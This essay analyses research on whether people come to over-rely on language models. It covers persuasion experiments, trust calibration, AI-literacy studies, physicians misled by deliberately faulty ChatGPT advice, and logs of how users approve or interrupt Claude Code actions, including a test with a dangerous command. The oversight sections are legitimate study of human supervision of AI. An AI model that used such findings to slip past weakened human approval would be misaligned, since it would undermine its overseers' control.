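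Feedback may still be useful, because a good adviser makes so few errors that accepting a larger share of them adds few mistakes. If these rates held over 100 questions and the good adviser were wrong on five, feedback would raise the number of its errors that a user accepts from about two to a little over three. With an adviser that is always wrong, feedback would lower the number from 48 to 21.

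The experiment supports half of OpenAI's argument that true answers in a familiar area make later false ones more dangerous. Feedback showed participants that the adviser had been right, as familiarity with the subject would have. But the experiment doesn't test whether trust carries over from one subject to another, such as from tax to medicine, because the fifth question was the same sort of puzzle as the other four.

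People were less likely to give up a correct answer when they were more confident in it. Across the four experiments, the researchers' statistical model predicts that a language model would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer they were 50% confident in, and 60% out of one they were 90% confident in. Participants who rated their own expertise in a subject more highly got more questions right at the start, but they weren't detectably harder to persuade.

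### Does reliance grow with use?

In Experiment 2, participants kept talking to the adviser but never learned how accurate it was. Their reliance didn't change systematically for any of the three advisers, which suggests that using a model isn't enough to make people rely on it more. Reliance on the helpful adviser had little room to rise, but the unhelpful one persuaded only 53% of the people who disagreed with it during the first four questions, so a rise would have been easy to see.

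Alternatively, reliance may start high and stay there until people see mistakes. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it on the first question, while human advisers persuaded 50%. In Experiment 1, where participants saw the answers, the mixed adviser's success rate fell from 77% on the first question to 54% on the fourth, and the unhelpful adviser's fell from 56% to 35%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in language models and rarely gain it.

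The evidence that reliance falls is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't rise. Reliance that starts at 83% can rise by at most 17 points, so an increase is hard to detect. In Experiment 4, the helpful model's success rose from 83% to 90%, which wasn't a significant change. But the comparison was uneven, because the adviser was usually right on the first question and right only half the time on the last. With a fairer baseline, success rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), though the result was weaker with another baseline (p = 0.10). In Experiment 3, the helpful adviser's success also rose without any feedback, from 65% on the first question to 100% on the fourth, but the last figure comes from only 18 conversations. A visible record of right answers seems likely to raise reliance a little further, but there is much less evidence that use alone does.

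People also tend to overestimate how likely a single answer is to be right. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments in which Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist there, and his colleagues gave 301 people 40 questions each from MMLU, along with a language model's answers. Participants consistently overestimated this likelihood. They were also more confident in longer explanations, even when the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate.

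The team calls the difference between what a model "knows" and what people think it knows the calibration gap. It is roughly the error in people's estimates of the model's accuracy minus the error in the model's own confidence. In an invented example, a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, its internal confidence averages 62%, and users put its accuracy at 80%. The model is off by 2 points and the users by 20, so the gap is 18 points. The researchers also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much worse people are than the model at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones.

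Both gaps narrowed when the model's wording matched its internal confidence, ranging from "I am not sure the answer is A" to "I am sure". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the team's paper, reports that this happened with all three models tested, although people's confidence generally remained less well calibrated than the model's. Such wording can give users some information about a single answer when they have no feedback on earlier ones, but only if the model's internal confidence is a fair guide to its accuracy.

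None of this explains why reliance starts high. Participants had probably used a language model before their first question in the laboratory, and some may have used ChatGPT for years. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% correctly guessed afterwards that their adviser was an AI. If earlier use had already raised their reliance, an experiment that starts with their first question to this adviser would measure reliance only after it had risen.

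### Trust that rises within a session

Trust ratings can rise even when reliance doesn't. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words within half an hour, with GPT-4.1 available in a panel beside the text. All had used a language model in the previous month. Before each new request to the model, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to support them and how confident they were that they could finish the essay on their own.

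On average, trust rose by 0.11 points per turn and self-confidence fell by about the same amount. Participants took 4.7 turns on average, for a total rise in trust of about half a point. Trust was stable for 76.5% of participants and rose by two points or more for 15.6%. Those whose trust rose had started at 4.0 on average, while the stable group had started at about 6.0. Part of this difference comes from the scale, which ends at 7, so trust that starts at 6 or 7 can't rise by two points. Still, the difference is consistent with many users starting with high trust and a smaller number starting lower and rising to a similar level.

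Rising trust doesn't by itself show over-reliance. An essay has no single correct answer, and the researchers didn't plant errors for participants to accept or catch. If GPT-4.1 was good at the task, someone whose trust rose from 4 to 6 may have been right to trust it more. To test for over-reliance, researchers would need to give some participants a worse model and see whether their trust rose just as much.

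Park and colleagues also measured how much of the final essay matched the model's wording and ideas, and found no significant difference between participants whose trust rose and those whose trust was stable. But participants who lost confidence in their own writing took more from the model than those whose confidence held steady, and asked it to edit their text more often. The study can't establish whether the loss of confidence led to the copying or the other way round.

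In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked participants to plan four events, such as a camping trip or a dinner party. The AI's advice came from GPT-4, and the researchers had deliberately removed an important step from each piece of it. In the first study, 200 people could ask for the advice, and they did so for 81% of the events. The removed step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who took advice and in 30% of the plans by those who declined. But those who declined were more confident planners to begin with, so the two groups aren't quite comparable.

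In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to get advice or work alone, and removed three steps from the advice instead of one. People with advice included 18% of the missing steps, and people without it included 25%. Since the groups were random, the advice itself made people less likely to think of what it left out. This resembles the complacency seen in automation research when advice is missing. People with advice still wrote more complete plans overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer against 44% for people working alone. Someone planning a dinner party may therefore be better off with incomplete advice than with none, but in a safety procedure, a missing step could matter more than all the steps the AI supplied.

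The second study also tested whether one use affects the next. The group with advice got it only for the second and third events. After planning an event with the AI's help, these participants' confidence in the AI had risen more than the other group's. By the start of the fourth event, the change in confidence didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.068), so a small lasting effect is possible. If most of the confidence gained on one event fades before the next, though, OpenAI's accountant may not carry much of her trust in tax answers over to medicine.

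### After a mistake

A model's mistake can make its users more careful, but they may also overreact. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people made predictions with the help of an AI system that was, on average, more accurate than they were. Those who saw the outcomes generally trusted it more over time, and their predictions improved. But after trusting the system on a case where they would have done better alone, they trusted it less on the next case and their predictions got worse.

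That drop is a form of under-reliance. Suppose a system does better than its user on seven cases out of ten, and she ignores it once after each of the three cases where it doesn't. If its failures are independent, it will still do better than her on 70% of the cases where she ignores it. These analyses were exploratory and the system wasn't a chatbot, so they are only suggestive for language models.

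A system's confident mistakes have a longer effect. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five answers with misleading confidence lowered people's trust over later interactions, which made them work less well with the system. When the system's confidence was misleading for only one type of question, people trusted it less on that type, so their trust showed some of what Lee and See call functional specificity.

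The experiments by Jones and colleagues are a partial follow-up with conversational models. Participants relied less on a model after it made four persuasive errors, but only if they saw the correct answers.

The timing of errors may matter too. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) summarises two studies by Patricia Kahr and colleagues (2023, 2024) that followed people's trust in AI advice over repeated tasks, including legal decisions. Trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation it gave and when the errors came. If people just counted right and wrong answers, as Clara does, the order of the answers would not affect their final estimate. An effect of timing means that they give more weight to some answers, perhaps the first or the most recent ones.

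The experiment by Jones and colleagues can't show how people's reliance on a language model changes after it misleads them. Their helpful adviser was right on the first four questions and could be wrong only on the fifth, which was the last. A sixth question would have shown whether the people it misled became wary of it, and continuing to a twentieth would have shown whether they came to trust it again.

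### From minutes to months

Participants in Experiment 1 had five conversations with the adviser, averaging 1.2 minutes each, so they spent about six minutes with it in total. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day asks five in half a day. De Jong points out that measurements taken right after a single session can't show whether an effect lasts.

More sessions of the same kind would still leave out much of what regular users do. Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so. This was necessary to measure persuasion, but it prevents the experiments from showing whether people check less over time. Participants also had only one task, whereas in the older automation research people missed failures mainly when other work competed for their attention. A student in these experiments could give a puzzle her full attention, unlike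 an employee using the same model between two meetings.

The participants got no money for correct answers and lost nothing by being wrong, so the experiments also don't show whether people would have resisted more if an error had mattered to them. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell a sensible reduction in checking from complacency.

Feedback in these experiments was also unusually simple, since participants either saw the correct answer at once or never saw it. In ordinary use, a person may find out weeks later that advice was bad, or may be unable to tell whether it caused the problem. Over a year, a user might learn as much from many such experiences as from four clear corrections, or she might never connect them with the model.

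Months of use could also weaken warnings that work in a single session. De Jong suggests that prompts to reflect may lose their effect with repetition, much as people learn to dismiss computer alerts without reading them. The same could happen to phrases such as "I am not sure", as OpenAI predicted in the GPT-4 system card. An experiment could test this by showing people well-calibrated expressions of doubt every day for several months, then measuring whether they still treat hedged answers differently from confident ones.

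## Comparisons of experienced and inexperienced users

A laboratory session gives people a few minutes of experience with a model. To study the effect of years of experience, researchers can compare people who already have different amounts of it, such as daily and occasional users, or senior and junior doctors. The experience in these comparisons is real, but researchers don't assign it at random, so people with more of it may also differ in other ways.

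Experienced and inexperienced users may differ because of self-selection, since people who already trust a model may use it more. Suppose 50 out of 100 people trust chatbots and accept 60% of their wrong answers, while the other 50 are sceptical and accept 30%. If 40 of the trusting people and 20 of the sceptics become daily users, the daily users will accept 50% of wrong answers on average and everyone else 37.5%. A researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that daily use makes people careless, although nobody in this example accepts more wrong answers than before.

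Self-selection can also make heavy users look more careless than they are. People who keep getting bad answers may give up on a model, leaving those whose questions it handles well. The remaining users may have good reason to check its answers less than the people who left did.

### Who checks a chatbot's answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what people did when they were free to check a chatbot's answers. The 199 participants answered six factual multiple-choice questions, each shown with the chatbot's suggested answer and its source links. The chatbot was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

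Excluding other AI tools, most participants opened web pages for either all six questions (82 people) or none (63). Only 1% of these visits were to pages the chatbot had linked to. Whether someone checked an answer this way depended almost entirely on the person rather than the question. In particular, participants were no more likely to open a web page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

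Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check answers by opening web pages or consulting another AI tool, and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Chatbot literacy, measured by asking people how well they knew seven AI-related terms, didn't predict checking.

The next table covers only the questions the chatbot got wrong. It shows the study's coefficients as odds ratios for a participant who is one standard deviation above average on each characteristic. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to 67%.

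| Characteristic | Odds of agreeing with the wrong answer | Odds of choosing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | × 2.0 | × 0.7 |
| Self-rated familiarity with the topic | × 1.5 | × 0.6 |
| Chatbot literacy | × 0.9 (not significant) | × 1.5 |
| Belief that the question is hard for the chatbot | × 0.15 | × 2.5 |

Participants with higher AI literacy answered more questions correctly, but they weren't detectably less likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. Each question had four options, so a participant could reject the chatbot's answer and still choose another wrong one. Literate participants may mainly have been better at finding the right answer after rejecting the chatbot's. The evidence for Yazan and colleagues' claim that AI literacy protects against over-reliance is therefore weaker than it seems.

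Familiarity with the topic seems to have done harm, but this result shows the risk of knowing a little about a subject and gives little evidence about experts. Participants rated their own familiarity, and the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from search results. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths, the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. The correct answer was a tigress that hunted people in Nepal and northern India. Someone who half remembers that mosquitoes are the world's deadliest animals would feel familiar with the topic and be glad to see the chatbot agree, but a historian of man-eating tigers would not.

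The study's closest measure of system familiarity was how often people used chatbots. Frequent users trusted chatbots more (a correlation of 0.33) and scored higher on literacy (0.41). Trust was associated with worse answers to these questions and literacy with better ones, so frequent use could have been associated with either. The researchers left frequency of use out of their statistical models because it overlapped with trust and literacy, so the study doesn't establish whether frequent users accepted more errors.

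The study also can't separate self-selection from an effect of use. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it", which is what OpenAI predicted in the GPT-4 system card. But she may have started using it all day because she trusted it. It is also unclear whether trust affected checking or checking affected trust. Participants rated their trust after the six questions, so those who had checked and found the chatbot wrong may have given lower ratings. Most people abandoned the survey when they learned about the browser extension, and those who stayed may not be typical.

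Participants who checked more web pages didn't get more questions right, though those who tended to consult other AI tools did. The choice of questions may partly explain the result for web pages. The researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict, so a participant who looked for a page confirming the chatbot's answer could often find one.

### AI literacy and self-assessment

A more widely reported result, from two studies led by researchers at Aalto University in Finland, is that people who know more about AI are worse at judging how well they do with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), participants worked on 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). They had to send it at least one message per problem, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right.

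| Group | People | Right answers (of 20) | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The first study had no control group, so the researchers compared its scores with those of 3,543 people who had done the same problems unaided in earlier research. Those people averaged 9.5, about three and a half points below the ChatGPT users. The second study added a group without AI and promised a bonus for accurate self-estimates, but ChatGPT users still overestimated their scores by nearly four points.

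The study's participants without AI overestimated their scores by just as much, even though they had no model to rely on. Overestimating one's score therefore can't be the same thing as over-reliance, but the two may be connected, because a user who thinks she has 17 answers right when she has 13 has less reason to go back and check.

The scores alone only hint at over-reliance. ChatGPT on its own averaged 13.65 in 100 runs, so it got about 6.35 problems wrong. Participants in Study 1 scored 0.67 lower. If ChatGPT was equally accurate in their conversations, they introduced slightly more errors than they corrected. But someone who corrected none of ChatGPT's errors and introduced 0.67 would get the same score as someone who corrected 3, about half of them, and introduced 3.67. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to compare each submitted answer with ChatGPT's answer in that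 conversation.

In Study 1, participants described how they had used ChatGPT. From these descriptions, the researchers classed 59% as highly trusting, meaning that they copied the problem into ChatGPT and took its answer without much thought. About 22% said they used it to check answers they had worked out themselves. These approaches made no obvious difference to participants' scores or to how accurately they judged their own scores.

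Confidence in single answers didn't reliably show which ones were right either. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer by the same person, confidence was higher for the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The group without AI in Study 2 did about as badly, at 61%.

Participants rated their own AI literacy on 31 items covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. In both studies, people who scored higher on technical understanding overestimated their results by more. The correlation was about 0.2, so technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. In Study 1, someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would have overestimated by about 0.8 of a problem more than the average participant. Practical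 use was not significantly linked to overestimation in either study, and critical appraisal had a small link only in the second.

In HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a press release about the research, Robin Welsch of Aalto says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The data can't show that literacy causes overconfidence, because some people rate themselves generously on everything, including their understanding of AI and their ability to solve logic problems. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported literacy has this weakness. They didn't give the literacy questionnaire to the group that worked without AI. If that group's more AI-literate members had also overestimated their scores, the link between literacy and overconfidence would have little to do with using ChatGPT.

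The studies provide even less evidence about the other kinds of familiarity. Some participants had taken the admission test before, but this evidently isn't a measure of their skill at it, so it doesn't identify subject experts. In Study 2, they did no better than the other participants even without AI (9.50 against 9.52).

### Training people to question a model

Researchers can avoid self-selection by assigning training at random. They can also observe behaviour instead of relying on what people say about their own knowledge, since the two can differ. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes an AI literacy workshop for students who then used a language model in a science task. The workshop had clearer effects on how the students worked with the model than on how they rated their own knowledge and attitudes. No single self-rating measure changed significantly after correction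 for the number of tests. The self-ratings also did not predict how the students regulated their use of the model or how well they did.

If people's ratings of their own AI knowledge on literacy questionnaires don't predict what they do, a link between those ratings and overconfidence is weak evidence about people who really do understand AI. It also means that a workshop may help even when a questionnaire given before and after it shows almost no change.

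Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For every case, they could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and the usual reference works, but they did not have to.

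The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Graders who didn't know each physician's group then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference in the share of cases where the physician's top diagnosis was correct was 18.3 points. The recommendations contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if the faulty advice didn't affect scores on the other three, it lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases it affected. According to NEJM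 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

This is strong evidence that faulty advice misleads doctors who have had such training. Every physician in the trial had taken it, so we can't tell from the results whether the training failed. The first row of the table below gives the trial's rounded results. I invented the other rows to show what untrained physicians might have done.

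| Physicians | Unaltered advice | Some faulty advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (the trial) | 85% | 73% | 12 points |
| Untrained, if training helps | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Untrained, if training does nothing | 85% | 73% | 12 points |
| Untrained, if training makes doctors overconfident | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

The trial's results are consistent with all three possibilities. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to receive AI training or not, then give faulty advice to half of each group. Comparing trained physicians with physicians who hadn't signed up for a course would reintroduce self-selection, since those who volunteer for 20 hours of AI training are probably already keener on AI.

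Two other trials also can't show how much AI training contributed to their results, because all the participants had it. A team including Sheikh and Alizai randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to test a behavioural nudge against automation bias with ChatGPT-5.1. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* included 60 physicians, all with AI training. Such trials can show whether a nudge helps trained doctors, or how they respond to a model.

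The physicians also knew medicine, but this didn't make them immune to over-reliance. The trial can't show how much their knowledge helped, because it didn't compare people who knew more about the subject with people who knew less.

### Does knowing the subject help?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from a new AI system but actually written by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

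| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers got more than twice as many mammograms right as the inexperienced ones when the suggestions were wrong, but all three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. Testing them only with a reliable system would therefore have shown almost no difference between the groups.

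This study separates the kinds of familiarity unusually well. The system was new to everyone, and everyone had seen the same ten correct suggestions, so the radiologists differed mainly in how well they could read a mammogram. Trust in AI is also less likely to have determined who counted as experienced than in studies of chatbot users, because becoming a senior radiologist doesn't depend on distrusting AI. Senior radiologists may still differ from their juniors in other ways. For example, many will have learned to read mammograms before such systems were common, and may be more used to relying on their own judgment.

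Even so, the most experienced group was wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. They might have made some of those mistakes anyway, but the gap between 82.3% and 45.5% is much too large for that to be the main explanation. Expertise reduced over-reliance but did not come close to removing it, which agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about experts and automation.

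The suggestions in that study were short ratings and didn't come from a language model. A model that gives reasons for its answer could be more persuasive, or it could give an expert more to find fault with. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* comes closer, testing 20 radiology residents at two levels of seniority on written breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model. The senior residents were much less likely to be misled, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If a junior resident had a 50% chance of being misled, that ratio would give a senior one a chance of about 8%. An effect this large from 20 people is likely to shrink in a bigger study, and the researchers call for larger samples at several hospitals. "Training level" in the paper means training in radiology, not in AI.

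*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI outputs. It adds that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check independently. The two findings are probably related, because someone who knows the subject can check an answer quickly.

In Clara's example, a check took a minute and was worthwhile only when the chance of an error was above 10%. If she knew tax well enough to check a tax answer in six seconds, checking would be worthwhile whenever that chance was above 1%. After twenty answers with no errors, she puts the chance at about 5%, so she would have good reason to keep checking. Someone who needed the full minute would stop, even if they trusted the model as much as she did and knew as little about how it works.

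This kind of protection would apply only to subjects Clara knows. When she asks about heart medicine, checking the answer may take her an hour, or she may be unable to check it. The radiologists were reading mammograms, which was their own work, so their results give no reason to think they would judge a chatbot's tax advice better than anyone else.

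## Surveys and usage records over months

To find out whether users change, researchers have to follow them over time, either by asking them the same questions every few months or by reading a product's logs. Comparing daily and occasional users at a single point in time can't show this. Surveys can cover every kind of use, but people can report only what they noticed and remember. Logs record what people did, though usually not whether the output they accepted was right.

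### Six months of surveys at one institute

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany three times over about six months. Each survey asked participants how they used AI and gave them four maths problems, which they could solve with or without ChatGPT. The easiest was to find 20% of 150, and the hardest was to maximise a profit under several constraints.

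| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Use AI every day | 52.4% | 63.8% | 95.7% |
| Use AI for difficult problems | 52.4% | 52.8% | 73.9% |
| Feel able to check answers to difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Average rating of AI's reliability (1 to 8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Answers to the four problems that were right | 75.0% | 76.1% | 72.3% |

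Between the first and last waves, AI use for difficult problems rose by more than 21 percentage points, while confidence in checking the answers fell by almost 18. Hümmer and colleagues call this a "verification paradox". It would be worrying if the same people were using AI more while becoming less able to check it.

The surveys didn't follow a fixed group. At least 15 of the 36 participants in the second wave were new, and at least 13 of those 36 had left by the third. The share of students rose from 43% to 61%. Any drop in the share of participants who felt able to check a geometry answer may therefore reflect students replacing lecturers, rather than individuals losing confidence.

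The samples are also very small. The 85.7% is 18 people out of 21 and the 68.1% is 15 out of 22, so there would have been no fall if four more people in the last wave had felt able to check. Treating the two waves as separate random samples gives a rough 95% confidence interval from a fall of 42 points to a rise of 7. The interval for the change in AI use also includes zero. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe the study as a pilot.

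Even a real fall in confidence wouldn't show that people had stopped checking, because the survey measured whether they felt able to check an answer, not whether they did. Someone who discovered a few wrong answers too late may have learned that checking is harder than she thought, so her lower confidence may be more accurate.

The results for the hardest problem hint more strongly at over-reliance. The share of participants who asked ChatGPT about it rose from 41% to 64%, and the share who thought their solution was correct rose from 64% to 94%. But only about half of the answers were correct in each wave (50%, then 48%). One table in the paper gives the second-wave figure as 13%, but the count of 11 correct answers out of 23 gives 48%.

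These percentages don't all describe the same people, though, because the question about correctness was meant for participants who had used ChatGPT, whereas the accuracy figures cover everyone who submitted an answer. The survey recorded whether people had asked ChatGPT but not what it told them, so some wrong answers may have been their own. Contrary to the paradox, the share who said they could prove their answer correct rose from 67% to 80% on this problem.

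By the third wave, the most common way of working on hard problems was to think first, then search the internet, then ask ChatGPT. The share of participants who did this rose from 14% to 39%. Searching first can give people something to compare ChatGPT's answer with, but it doesn't necessarily mean they check the answer. The share who used AI for "checking of correctness" also rose, from 52% to 70%, but this isn't verification if they used ChatGPT to check its own work.

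### Trust after people notice errors

Ratings of AI's reliability rose between the first two waves and then stayed level, even though daily use became almost universal. Trust may have levelled off while use kept growing, but a change in participants could also explain the pattern.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about how they had reacted to made-up answers (hallucinations). Nearly 80% used language models daily or weekly, and about two-thirds of the users said they had come across hallucinations. Of those asked how this affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

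People whose trust didn't change may still have taken the errors seriously. One participant had been "very skeptical from the beginning", and a user who expects mistakes has little reason to change her mind when she finds one. Some of those who lost trust had probably never heard of hallucinations until they saw an example in the survey, so their answers reflect the effect of the survey more than that of months of use.

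Another 14% weren't sure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. Any survey about over-reliance has this problem, because the errors that matter are the ones people accepted, and people may still not know they were errors.

About 11% of participants said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted the information completely when it was acceptable to be wrong, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. Someone who had sensibly reduced their checking would behave this way, although people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

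Ryser and colleagues also cite two international surveys. According to one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees rely on a model's output without checking its accuracy, and over half have made mistakes at work because they relied on it too much. According to the other, by the accounting firm EY, fewer than a third of users regularly check what AI produces. Unchecked use therefore seems common, but these percentages combine new and long-standing users, so they aren't evidence that familiarity causes it.

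In a field study by Kahr and colleagues (2025) that de Jong summarises, logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Their trust seemed to depend on the system's performance, transparency and consistency, and on their own values. The system was probably not a language model, since the study's title calls it an "AI Planning System".

This may be reasonable. A planner who knows which routes a system gets wrong can trust it on the others, like a user who has learned to check only a model's arithmetic. But the finding is about trust, and it doesn't show whether the planners over-relied on the system. That depends on how many of its bad plans they carried out.

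### Automatic approval and interruptions

Usage records don't depend on anyone's memory. Some of the most detailed come from coding agents, which are language models with tools for actions such as editing files and running commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

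People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

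People may supervise the agent less as they get used to it, much as OpenAI predicted in the GPT-4 system card. Experienced users no longer look at each command before it runs, and they still let more than nine turns in ten pass without stepping in. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that these users now supervise differently, watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. New users rarely need to interrupt, the company argues, because they can refuse an action before it happens.

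That last point makes the rise in interruptions harder to interpret. Refusing an action is also a way of stepping in, and the interruption rate leaves it out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts. Suppose a new user gets three prompts per turn, rejects each with a probability of 3%, and also interrupts 5% of turns. If these events are independent, she steps in during

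1 − 0.97³ × 0.95 ≈ 13%

of turns. An experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts 9% of turns steps in less often than she does. If the new user gets only one prompt per turn, however, her rate is about 8% and the experienced user steps in slightly more. So a higher interruption rate is compatible with either more or less intervention overall.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, Anthropic found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but only from one turn in 20 to one in 11, and The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

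Developers may correct coding agents more often after a turn than during it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, about 69% of them with Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to share their logs. These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but pushed back in their next message in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting a failure. Developers can supervise an agent without interrupting it, by reading the finished code and asking for changes.

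Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, people have less to correct, so the drop looks more sensible than complacent. But Anthropic's staff know the agent unusually well, and other users may not judge as accurately when to intervene.

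### Testing approval with a dangerous command

If users reject 3% of permission prompts, they approve 97%. Anthropic suggests that many of them click without reading, but we can't conclude this from the approval rate alone, since most commands are probably safe. Two users with the same approval rate can approve different numbers of harmful commands, just as Ana and Ben accepted the same number of answers but different numbers of wrong ones.

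Telling such users apart requires knowing which commands were harmful. In a test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The command wouldn't actually run, and the testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

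Unlike approvals in ordinary usage records, approving the dangerous command was clearly over-reliance. The decline over a session also fits complacency, since a long run of safe commands doesn't make an obviously dangerous one safer. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, which would help rule this out.

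The testers also worked in an environment made for the study, so a destructive command couldn't damage their own projects. Developers may be more careful with code they need. In real use, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may read plans more closely, or plans may need changing more often.

Anthropic also had a reason to show that human approval works badly. It published the test when it was replacing permission prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used this check by default. Records of automatic approval after that date will therefore reflect the company's choice of default as well as users' own choices.

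Mental effort may partly explain why people approve things they haven't properly examined. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they didn't fully understand. This is an association between two self-reports, and the code may have been fine. But the finding resembles those of the automation experiments, in which people missed failures mainly when they had other work to do.

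### When the records include the quality of the work

Logs are more informative when researchers can also see what the user accepted. Baumann and colleagues matched each session to the code the developer eventually saved, and ran a program that scans code for security weaknesses.

Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code the agents produced ended up in the developers' saved work. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, developers kept 65.0% of its output, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the developer and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that developers may have kept a larger share in vibe coding sessions because the output was better or because they looked at it less closely.

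The security scan results fit the second explanation better. Code from vibe-coding sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many weaknesses per saved line as code from the shared sessions, and about 3.8 times as many as code that people wrote alone. So developers kept more of the agent's output in the sessions where the saved code was less secure. However, they may have been working on different things, such as quick prototypes and products for customers, and a scanner can flag harmless code. The comparison is between ways of working, so it doesn't show whether developers become less careful with experience.

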